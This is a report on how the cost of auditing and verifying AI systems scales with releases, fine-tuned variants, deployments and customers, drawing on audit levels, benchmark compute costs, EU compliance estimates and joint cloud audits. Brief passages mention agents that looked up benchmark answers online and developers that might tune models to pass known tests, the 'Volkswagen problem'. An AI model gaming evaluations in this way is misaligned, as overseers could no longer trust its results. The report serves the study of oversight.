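# How the cost of auditing and verifying AI grows with the number of deployments and customers

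## What is being verified, and what counts as one deployment?

AI verification means checking whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, matches a stated claim or meets a required condition. AI companies have mostly done this themselves, but governments are starting to want outsiders to do it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law, enacted in July 2026, that requires large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Only a few companies train such models, and each may release a few a year. Other firms then modify the models, and businesses, hospitals and public bodies use them in thousands of settings. The cost of verification therefore depends a good deal on what an auditor has to count.

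### One product, several questions

A medical product illustrates these layers. OpenAI trains general-purpose models and sells access to them. It also sells reinforcement fine-tuning, which lets customers further train an OpenAI model by rewarding good answers on their own tasks. Ambience Healthcare, a software firm, used this service to build a model that assigns ICD-10 codes, the standard diagnosis codes on medical records and bills. Ambience Healthcare (2025) announced that the model beat physicians at this task by 27%. NBC Miami reported that more than 40 health-care organisations use Ambience's technology. One of them is Cleveland Clinic, where Ambience's AI Scribe records a patient's visit through a phone app and drafts the medical note. Cleveland Clinic's *Less Typing, More Talking* reports that more than 4,000 clinicians use it and that it has been used for a million visits so far.

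Suppose that the coding model is part of what the clinic bought, and that somebody asks whether "the AI" is compliant.

Verification at OpenAI concerns the base model and the company, including whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack and whether the safeguards work as described. OpenAI holds the evidence, which consists of the model's internals, training records and internal test results. At Ambience, the questions are whether fine-tuning improved the coding without damaging anything else, and whether the 27% figure would hold up on a test that somebody else designed. Ambience holds the training data and test set for those questions.

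The clinic faces a different question again. It requires physicians to review and approve every note and patients to give verbal consent, so an auditor would want to know whether busy physicians really read what they approve. The clinic also has evidence from choosing the product. About 250 physicians from more than 80 specialties tried five competing tools, and the pilot team measured the accuracy of the notes and the time physicians spent closing charts. European law puts similar evidence in the hands of the organisation that uses a system. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of one provision of the EU AI Act, says that users of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor operation and keep logs for at least six months. (These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article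 26*.)

The patient wants to know whether one particular note is right, and only the people who were in the room can judge that.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same chain in general terms, from developer to user to "recipient", and concludes that no single actor in it has a complete picture. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that a company sees little of the chain beyond its own contractual partners, a limit researchers call the "accountability horizon". For example, each organisation in the chain can add to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. Each addition can change the model's behaviour considerably, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation sees only the part it wrote. Even when the parties know that an AI hiring tool produced a discriminatory outcome, they may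 be unable to tell which component caused it, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

An auditor with access to one link can therefore assess only that link. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has already audited the underlying model. A hospital could commission a careful inspection of its own scribe and still have to take OpenAI's part on trust.

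### Audit, evaluation, verification and monitoring

People use these four words loosely, but the activities cost different amounts. An evaluation measures or characterises something, such as how many errors the scribe makes per hundred notes. Verification checks whether a specific claim or condition holds, such as the 27% figure. It usually requires an evaluation first, in this case counting coding errors.

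An audit is a structured, independent examination against a standard, and may include both. It produces a report, which Brundage and colleagues say should state the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions stay valid, and what the company should fix. Monitoring continues after the audit ends and produces a running record, with alerts when something changes enough to undermine an earlier conclusion.

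Sources define "audit" differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes audits as verification and treats evaluation separately. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) use "audit" to include evaluation and monitoring as well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) limits the term to examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for the broader process. Two price quotes for "an AI audit" may therefore cover quite different work.

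Audits may also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which express how much confidence an audit can support. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. Cost rises with each level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

### What counts as one deployment

A deployment is one model used by one customer in one setting, with its own instructions, tools and users. Cleveland Clinic's scribe is therefore one deployment. The 4,000 clinicians are its users, and they sent queries, or single requests to the model, during the million visits. Ambience's fine-tuned model is a variant, and if all 40 organisations run it, it accounts for at least 40 deployments.

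It isn't always clear where one deployment ends and another begins. The clinic chose Ambience partly because the product might later generate clinical orders and recommend billing codes. A wrong order can hurt a patient in ways that a clumsy sentence in a note can't, so it seems right to count ordering as a second deployment, even with the same model and the same staff. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may need independent verification. One could go further and count each of the clinic's 80-odd specialties separately, since a psychiatric consultation sounds very different from an orthopaedic one. The number of deployments is therefore partly a matter of convention, and dividing them more finely raises the cost of verification.

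Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only within a recorded boundary, which specifies the system's version, its purpose, its users, its data, its connected tools and the controls around it. They say a finding should not transfer automatically to another workflow, customer base, jurisdiction or population, and a new version of the model should get a fresh review. On a strict reading, 40 hospitals need 40 findings, and all 40 must be reviewed again when the model is updated. But the word "automatically" lets an auditor apply a finding to another setting when there is good reason to think the two are alike. They also accept that many uses need no independent check. How far auditors can reuse findings will probably affect the total cost more than the price of any single check.

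### A cost model in five parts

The pieces fit into one sum:

Total cost = *F* + (*r* × releases) + (*v* × variants) + (*d* × deployments inspected) + (*q* × queries checked)

*F* is the fixed cost of examining the developer as an organisation, including its security, how it handles incidents, and who has the authority to stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues think auditors need this wider view to avoid what they call abstraction errors, where someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. *F* stays the same whether the developer has ten customers or ten thousand. Many customers can rely on the same report, which saves money by avoiding repeat examinations.

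The second term is the cost of checking each new model, *r*, times the number of models released. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) separate the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it. A developer or auditor can spread the development cost over many releases. The running cost, in computing, time and staff, recurs with every model, though automation can reduce it. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary route to compliance with the EU AI Act, developers also need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

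The next cost is for variants, at *v* each. Fine-tuning can improve a model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, and Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, doubt that the original developer could foresee every modification. The number of variants also grows with the previous term. If a developer releases three base models in a year and 50 software firms rebuild their products on each, there are 150 variants to consider. Automated tests and a quick screen to set aside trivial changes can reduce the work.

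The fourth term multiplies *d* by the number of deployments that somebody inspects, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. Inspection means reading the customer's instructions to the model, interviewing staff and going through logs. Much of that evidence is on the customer's premises and takes a person to interpret, so inspectors can automate less of this work and have to rely more on sampling.

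The cost per query, *q*, may by contrast be tiny, but there are millions of queries. Software can scan them all, or people can read a sample, and most practical schemes would do both.

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Reuse saves mainly on development, and automation saves mainly on collection. Judgement is harder to make cheaper, at least when auditors must decide whether a hospital's physicians are paying attention. A higher assurance level raises *F* and all four unit costs, because the auditors take less on trust at every point. The sum leaves out some burdens, including the disruption to a business while auditors are on site, which Mougan and colleagues count as a separate cost.

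### Three shapes of growth

As the number of deployments grows, the amount of checking can stay constant, grow more slowly, or grow in proportion. The table uses a square-root rule for the middle case.

| Checks required | 10 deployments | 1,000 deployments | 100,000 deployments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant: one audit of the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slower than proportional: square root, rounded up | 4 | 32 | 317 |
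| Proportional: every deployment | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The square root comes from existing practice. The International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023) sets the minimum sample for a certifier's first audit of an organisation with many sites at the square root of the number of sites. For 1,700 local bank branches, the certifier visits 42 and also examines the head office that controls them.

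Suppose, for illustration, that auditing a developer and its models costs 1,000 units and inspecting one deployment costs 1. With 10 deployments, inspecting all of them adds only 1% to the total cost, so there is little reason to sample. With 1,000 deployments, full inspection doubles the total. With 100,000, the total is 101,000 units under full inspection and 1,317 under the square-root rule.

Sampling does not guarantee the middle row, however. An auditor who always inspects 1% of deployments does a hundredth of the work, but that work still grows in proportion to the number of deployments, from 1,000 inspections at 100,000 deployments to 10,000 at a million. AI customers will also often fail the accreditation rule's conditions. The sites must do very similar work under a single management system, and the central office must have the power to make them correct their faults. The International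 Accreditation Forum expressly bars sampling for independent organisations that someone has grouped together. A bank's branches qualify, but forty hospitals that buy the same scribe look much more like the excluded case. Where sampling is inappropriate, the first audit has to cover every site.

### Two meanings of "proportionate"

In the table, "proportional" describes a cost that rises in step with a count, whereas a "proportionate" rule is one whose burden is matched to something, though people disagree about what that should be.

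One answer is to match spending on testing to the risk. In EU law a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues explain that, for AI testing, this means a test must yield real information about the risk, no less burdensome test would do as well, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They give the example of three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the vulnerable lines of code. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so testing may stop there. If the model succeeds, the regulator can ask for BountyBench, which is more realistic and takes more work to set up, or for CyberGym, which seems to be the most expensive of the three.

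Obligations can also be scaled to a firm's resources. One recital of the *Code of Practice* ties the degree of scrutiny to the risk, and another allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) combines risk and resources in a single definition, under which obligations match the associated risk so that organisations have the resources to comply.

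Lighter requirements for small firms work well enough when their products are harmless, but not when a small firm removes a powerful model's safeguards or sells a fine-tuned model to 40 hospitals. Williams and colleagues note that those who modify other companies' models range from individuals to large corporations. They warn that such modifications can increase risk, and that regulation can weigh disproportionately on smaller actors. A five-person company in Ambience's position needs a thorough check because of the risk, but has the means for only a light one. The *Code of Practice* suggests a partial solution. Its example of relief for small firms is an exemption from some reporting, which reduces paperwork and can leave the testing unchanged. This helps only to the extent that the paperwork is what's expensive. If the firm can't afford the testing itself, either someone else pays for it,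 perhaps the upstream developer or a public fund, or the hospitals and their patients bear a risk that nobody has checked.

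## What does a single audit or evaluation cost?

Prices run from under €10,000 for an outside check of one narrow product to several million dollars a year for permanent oversight of a frontier developer. The expensive end is easier to describe because Brundage and colleagues estimated a price for each of their four assurance levels, though "with very high uncertainty".

### Four levels of audit

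| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through its API, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months, at least | Key systems in more depth, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models and their internals, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
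| 4: very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and the hardware itself | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, a small team tests one system for dangerous abilities and interviews key staff about how the company is run. The auditors can do some things that ordinary customers can't, such as switching off the filters that block certain requests, but they take the company's word for most of what it tells them. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. They would probably have noticed a glaring problem, but they could easily have missed an ability that takes skill to draw out of the model, or a second model that the company never mentioned.

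Level 2 auditors gather more of the evidence themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of past release decisions, and ask staff whether anyone follows the written policies. They also check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. Otherwise, a hospital could rely on a good report about a model it doesn't use. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

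At level 3, auditors can look at anything, and they follow training runs and launches as they happen. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections, several audit teams that work independently of one another, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Neither level was feasible in January 2026, so the prices for both are guesses. They thought prompt investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. For now, they recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

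The prices are also hard to compare because they cover different things. A level 1 audit covers one system, so its price is mostly *r*, the cost of checking a new model. A developer that released three models a year and had each audited at this level would spend between $900,000 and $1.8 million. A level 2 audit examines the company's practices more broadly, so its price includes part of *F*, the fixed cost of examining the developer. A level 3 audit covers everything the company does from the start, so one more release should add fairly little to the price. For a developer that releases often, the extra cost of the higher levels may be smaller than the table suggests.

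Automation and reuse could lower these prices over time. But Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may want to spend more on computing as the consequences of missing a problem become more serious, which could cancel the saving.

### The computing bill

Auditors have to pay for the computing that their tests use. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for AI agents. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The tasks included fixing software bugs, helping airline customers and reproducing the results of scientific papers. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run and about $4,400 a model. A later reproduction by another researcher cost $46,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*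 (2026).

A single run is weak evidence, however, because an agent may complete a task once and fail the next time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. If each attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed fewer than 2% of the tasks all eight times. It must have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others, and one attempt at each isn't enough to tell which. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 a model.

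Even $36,000 is only 6% to 12% of the estimated price of a level 1 audit. The comparison is loose, since these benchmarks mostly measure general ability and an auditor would want others that measure danger. But it suggests that most of an auditor's fee pays for people's time. Kapoor and colleagues report that, before they built shared software for the job, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week.

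Someone also has to check what the agents did. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of four benchmarks with a language model's help and found problems they could not have found from the scores alone. Some agents looked up the answers online, and some used the wrong credit card to book a flight. One of the agent programs had access to leaked test data, so the researchers had to discard its results after spending a significant sum on them.

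The computing cost of one benchmark also varies with the product being tested. One complete evaluation on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning, costs between $7.80 and $2,829. SWE-bench Verified Mini, which consists of 50 software problems, costs between $4 and $1,600. Part of this variation comes from the price of tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rest comes largely from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and decides how many steps it may take. Hugging Face estimates that small choices in a scaffold can change the cost tenfold.

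Higher spending doesn't reliably produce better results. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. An auditor must test whatever combination the customer uses, even if a cheaper one works as well, so two deployments of the same model may cost very different amounts to check.

### Why some tests shrink and others don't

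Evaluators can greatly reduce the cost of some tests. On HELM, a large collection of question-and-answer tests, researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking of models, because the differences between models showed up in a small share of the questions. Another team cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

For agent evaluations, the largest saving Hugging Face reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method keeps only tasks that agents completed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails don't help distinguish between agents. But each remaining task still takes many steps, and its outcome still varies between attempts.

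Some of the most realistic tests can hardly be shortened. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers from scratch, and one evaluation costs about $9,500. OpenAI also offers a version that skips running the agent's code and costs less than half as much, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the papers' results, which is presumably what most people want to know.

Auditors should be careful with these savings even where they are available, because the researchers were trying to preserve a ranking of models. An auditor usually wants to know whether a particular product fails too often, and a serious failure may be rare. If a medical scribe gets a drug dose wrong in one note out of every 1,000, a random sample of 100 notes has about a 90% chance of containing no such error. A hundred questions may therefore be far too few to decide whether a model is safe, even if they are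 enough to decide which of two models is better.

### Cheaper models, longer tests

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If agent tests followed the same 13-fold trend, the $320,000 set of repeated runs would cost about $25,000 after a year and under $2,000 after two.

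Falling prices would make audits cheaper only if auditors kept testing models of the same ability, and the auditor of a new frontier model can't do that. New models tend to be larger and to reason at greater length before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, a somewhat slower decline than Roodman and Bye's, while the cost of running the best available model through a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Their explanation is that computing may become ten times cheaper while the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, so the total cost rises tenfold. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or went up.

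Auditors also have to replace tests as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now master within months some tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. The new tests tend to involve the longer tasks that are hardest to shrink. Auditors also tend to pay full price for results that somebody else already has, because evaluators seldom publish their detailed records.

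The effect of these trends depends on what is being audited. For a new frontier model, the computing bill is more likely to rise than to fall. But a hospital's AI scribe will do much the same task next year as this year, so once someone has written good tests for it, rerunning them should get steadily cheaper unless the vendor moves to a larger model. The same is true of routine checks on variants and queries, where a model of fixed ability can often do the grading. These savings matter a good deal because variants and queries far outnumber frontier releases.

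Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows with time, from 66% a quarter when models first reach a score to 32% a quarter two years later. Even the slower rate is nearly a fivefold drop each year, but the wages of the person who interviews the hospital's physicians are unlikely to fall in the same way.

### What the audited company spends on itself

The auditor's fee may be the smaller part of the cost, because a company has to test its own product and organize its records before an outsider can check them. The EU AI Act requires this work of companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that determine who gets into a school. Among other things, these companies need a quality management system, which sets out who is responsible for design, testing and correction, and how to do them.

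The best-known estimate comes from *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had led a study for the European Commission the year before. It puts the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Companies that already have such a system would pay less.

An outside assessor may cost much less than this. The software vendor Wavect reports that notified bodies (organisations authorised to certify products under EU law) in German-speaking countries quoted €8,000 for a narrow system and €25,000 or more for a complex one. Even the cheapest new quality management system costs nearly eight times as much as a €25,000 assessment. However, these quotes reflect one vendor's experience, and many high-risk systems don't need an outside assessor at all.

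The two costs also grow differently, because a company sets up its quality management system once but pays the assessor for each product. With one product, a €193,000 system and a €25,000 fee come to €218,000. With ten products, the total is €443,000, or €44,300 each. These sums leave out upkeep and the testing and paperwork for each product. A large software company can spread the cost of preparation over many products, while a start-up with a single product has to recover all of it from that product's customers.

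For developers of general-purpose models, the same kind of expense is small compared with the cost of the model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) examined a draft of the Act and estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model. It made deliberately pessimistic assumptions that five people would work full-time for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the model would fail its first external evaluation and need another. At the prices from Brundage and colleagues, a level 1 audit adds a similar share, between 0.3% and 1.2%, to the cost of training a frontier model, if training costs $50 million to $100 million, as Hugging Face assumes.

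The cost per worker can be much higher for a small firm. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* claims that a company with 50 workers and one high-risk product would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. That is €6,400 to €12,000 per worker, before annual costs of up to €150,000. The article argues against the Act, and its figures may be high. But even the low end of the CEPS estimate comes to almost €3,900 per worker for a company of that size.

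Employers that use AI to screen job applicants also face preparation costs. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes California's official estimate for its rules on automated decisions, which cover employment, housing, education and financial services. To tell people about the tool and let them opt out, each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, which would cost about $22,000 to $33,000 in the first year. A bias audit, which tests whether the tool favours some groups of applicants over others, would cost extra.

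The official figure also assumes the company's own staff do the work. Rinehart found a market rate of $395 an hour for contract engineers, more than four times the official wage. At that rate, the same job costs between $95,000 and $142,000. Rinehart doesn't expect every business to hire contractors, but small businesses often have nobody in-house who could do the work.

### How reliable the estimates have been

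Official estimates of these costs have a poor record, and so do some critics' estimates. For the EU AI Act, for example, the Commission originally expected companies to pay €10,000 at most, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the figure for a small or medium-sized firm at up to €400,000, 40 times as much.

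Most of that gap comes from a disagreement about whether to count the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller included it. Commission staff left it out because, they said, most companies that make AI already have such a system. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added its highest set-up cost to a year's upkeep. That estimate is fair for a company that starts with nothing but misleading for one that already has a system.

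Mueller's total of €31 billion has a more serious problem. The CEPS study estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system, but only if the system was high-risk and the company met none of the requirements already. CEPS believes Mueller applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The study assumed that about 10% of systems would be high-risk, so applying the 17% only to those systems would by itself cut the total to roughly €3 billion.

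Niestadt reports that the Commission has since acknowledged that several of its own estimates may have been too low. Four years after CEPS objected to Mueller's figure of €400,000, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) still gave it as a possible cost of compliance in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, and argued that such sums give companies a reason to look for loopholes.

Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each if there are 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each if there are five. Industry groups called the total far too low, and one executive thought the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

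Government estimates of the burden a rule will impose can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government. It found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely checked the estimate once the rule was in force.

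Rinehart also asked three chatbots how long a California business would need for a required risk assessment. Two estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, and the third estimated 90 to 250. The official estimate is 120 hours. Rinehart takes this as a sign that the official numbers are too optimistic, but it is weak evidence because the chatbots' estimates are also guesses.

The computing cost figures are more reliable, because Kapoor and colleagues ran the tests and paid for them. Anyone budgeting for an audit can reasonably estimate the computing bill by running a small trial first. Labour costs are larger and much less certain, and they depend heavily on how well the company has kept its records before the audit.

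## Can one audit of a developer serve all its customers?

Much of the work in auditing an AI developer is the same whoever pays for it. Suppose 1,000 businesses use one developer's model and each commissions its own level 1 audit for $300,000, the bottom of the estimated range. Together they spend $300 million, and the developer has to receive about four new audit teams every working day. If all 1,000 instead use one independent auditor's report, the audit costs $300,000, or $300 per customer.

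In practice, few of those businesses would pay $300,000 to inspect a supplier. Most would trust the developer without checking, so the main benefit of sharing an audit may be that one happens at all.

The $300 figure also assumes, optimistically, that one report covers every customer's questions. *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) uses a more cautious example to explain joint audits of cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet. In this example, a full audit takes 100 units of effort, with 80 spent on matters that concern every customer and 20 on matters that concern only one.

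| Customers | Each audits alone | 80 units shared, 20 each | One report for everybody |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 280 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,080 | 100 |

With two customers, the joint audit saves 40%. With 1,000 it saves almost 80%, which is the limit because each new customer still adds 20 units. Reducing the shared part of the audit would hardly change the total of 20,080 units, but reducing each customer's own part from 20 units to 5 would cut it to about 5,000. Girg and Bahnemann chose their numbers for illustration, and the split between shared and customer-specific work in an AI audit may be quite different.

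### Shared reports on cloud services

Cloud providers faced this problem before AI developers did. Amazon Web Services has too many customers to let each one inspect its data centres. The usual solution is a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accountant tests the provider's controls (the procedures and technical measures that protect data and keep the service running). The provider gives the same report to every customer that asks. A "Type 2" report covers how well the controls worked over a period of months, not just on one day.

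AI developers have adopted the same arrangement. Through OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, customers can get a SOC 2 Type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026, which covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The Journal of Accountancy lists a fifth possible subject, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, but OpenAI doesn't list it as covered. A hospital couldn't learn from the report whether a model picks the right diagnosis codes.

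Customers still need to review the audit report themselves. Deloitte (2025) suggests questions to ask about any such report, including whether it covers the services and locations the customer uses, whether the auditor is reputable, and what the supplier did about any failures. Customers should also check for periods the report doesn't cover. For example, someone who reads OpenAI's report in December 2026 gets no evidence about the previous five months.

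Suppliers also design their controls assuming that customers will operate certain controls themselves. Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* explains that readers of a SOC report must assess these customer controls and act on them. For example, a developer can encrypt stored conversations and restrict its own employees' access, but a customer's former employees can still read the conversations if the customer never closes their accounts. An accountant auditing only the developer would not notice this. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a supplier's report helps the customer assess risk but doesn't relieve the customer of responsibility.

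A chain of suppliers needs a chain of reports. Ambience could rely on OpenAI's report, but Cleveland Clinic would also need one about Ambience.

### Joint audits by banks

European banks needed more than a report, because their regulators expect them to have unrestricted rights to audit important suppliers. It was impractical for each bank to use those rights by itself. In HashiCorp's *Agile with Compliance*, a speaker from Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, recalls that a full audit didn't fit the culture of the American cloud companies. Auditing AWS or Microsoft would also have been far too big a job for Deutsche Börse alone.

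In 2017 it therefore joined other institutions in the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which tried out a joint audit on AWS and moved on to Microsoft the next year. Urbas (2021), of Google Cloud, put the membership at 39 banks and insurers. The procedure that Girg and Bahnemann describe runs roughly as follows:

1. Each bank secures audit rights in its own contract with the provider, and nominates at least one auditor and one legal contact.
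2. The provider waives its confidentiality agreements so that the banks can discuss what they find.
3. The banks agree on the most severe risks and a detailed plan, and send the provider a first request for documents.
4. Their auditors work remotely and at the data centres, and share all the evidence within the group.
5. They write up their factual observations, and the provider checks the facts.
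6. Each bank decides for itself what the observations mean for its own business.

The banks thus share the work of collecting evidence, but each bank judges the evidence for itself. This makes sense because the same weakness can matter a lot to a bank that processes payments in the cloud and very little to one that only hosts its public website there. The group doesn't hire an outside firm for everyone, and each bank pays its own costs.

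The auditors examine what Girg and Bahnemann call security "of" the cloud, which includes the buildings, the hardware and the provider's staff. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and decides which employees get access, what they may do and what the system logs. An AI developer and its customers divide responsibility in much the same way. The developer secures the model, and the customer writes instructions for it and chooses its tools.

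Joint audits can be slow, however. AWS reports that its 2024 audit ran from February to December, with fieldwork at two sites and a scope limited to selected services and company-wide controls. Data centres and hiring procedures change slowly enough for an audit of that length, but a developer that releases three models a year might replace a model before the auditors finish examining it. A joint audit this slow would therefore be better suited to examining the developer's organisation than to examining any one model.

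### What European law accepts

The EU has written these methods into its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risks in finance. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) allow a bank to check a supplier of critical services through its own audit, a pooled audit, a third party's certificate or an audit report from the supplier.

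Over time, though, the bank is not allowed to rely solely on certificates and supplier reports, and it may use them only if eight conditions are met. Among other things, it has to confirm that they cover the systems and controls it depends on, keep checking that they are up to date, and confirm that the auditor is competent. Its contract must also let it request a different scope and carry out its own audit. Every bank has to do this work, so some cost per customer remains however cheap the shared report becomes.

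EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, considered in 2025 whether a regular joint audit could replace separate audits by each firm. It gave a qualified yes in *DORA 252*. Each firm's management stays responsible for approving the auditor, frequency, scope and method, and each firm must keep the right to conduct its own audit.

EU supervisors also examine the most important suppliers themselves. Sikder (2026), in *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*, reports that the supervisors have designated 19 suppliers as critical. Each has one lead overseer, supported by a joint examination team. The European Banking Authority's *DORA oversight* stresses that this oversight "complements, rather than replaces" the banks' own duties. Vixio's *ESAs’ List Of Critical ICT Providers Marks A Key Milestone* warns that suppliers may argue that it does replace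 them and offer customers weaker contracts. A bank could then still be liable for managing the risk but have less power to investigate it.

A bank that runs a critical function on a developer's model would probably have to treat the developer as a supplier under these rules. Governments could use the same design outside finance, with one public body examining a handful of AI developers while hospitals and employers remain responsible for how they use the models.

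### Certifying the organisation

Customers can reuse an audit of the developer's organisation for longer than an audit of one model. A finding about a model may lapse when the next model is released, but the security team and the procedure for approving a launch usually stay in place. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the case for auditing organisations instead of individual models. Brundage directs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits.

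They also discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A developer that knows a test is coming could similarly prepare a model to do well on it. An auditor who also interviews staff and reads internal records is more likely to find out.

Organisations can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI, choose controls and review whether they work. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes an audit in two stages. Auditors spend one or two days reviewing documents, then three to nine days, sometimes more, checking whether the organisation manages its risks in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with an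 annual check that takes a third of the original time.

ISO (2025) has since published a companion standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which includes a method for calculating how long an audit should take. The accounting firm Sensiba gives the number of auditor-days for each size of organisation. A "producer" is responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying AI products, while a "user" only uses them.

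| People in AI-related roles | Producer | User | Several roles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Between the first band and the last, the typical number of people rises about 27-fold, but a producer's audit takes only 2.6 times as many days. The count includes contractors and support staff whose work affects how the organisation manages AI, but not customers. A producer with 150 people in these roles therefore needs 13 auditor-days whether it has 100 customers or 100,000, unless it hires more of them to serve those customers. Frontier developers employ more people than Sensiba's figures cover, so their audits would take longer.

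The initial audit and two annual checks take about 22 auditor-days over three years, or roughly ten minutes per customer for a developer with 1,000 customers. If each customer also had to hold a certificate, the first round of audits alone would take 3,500 auditor-days, assuming each customer has up to ten people.

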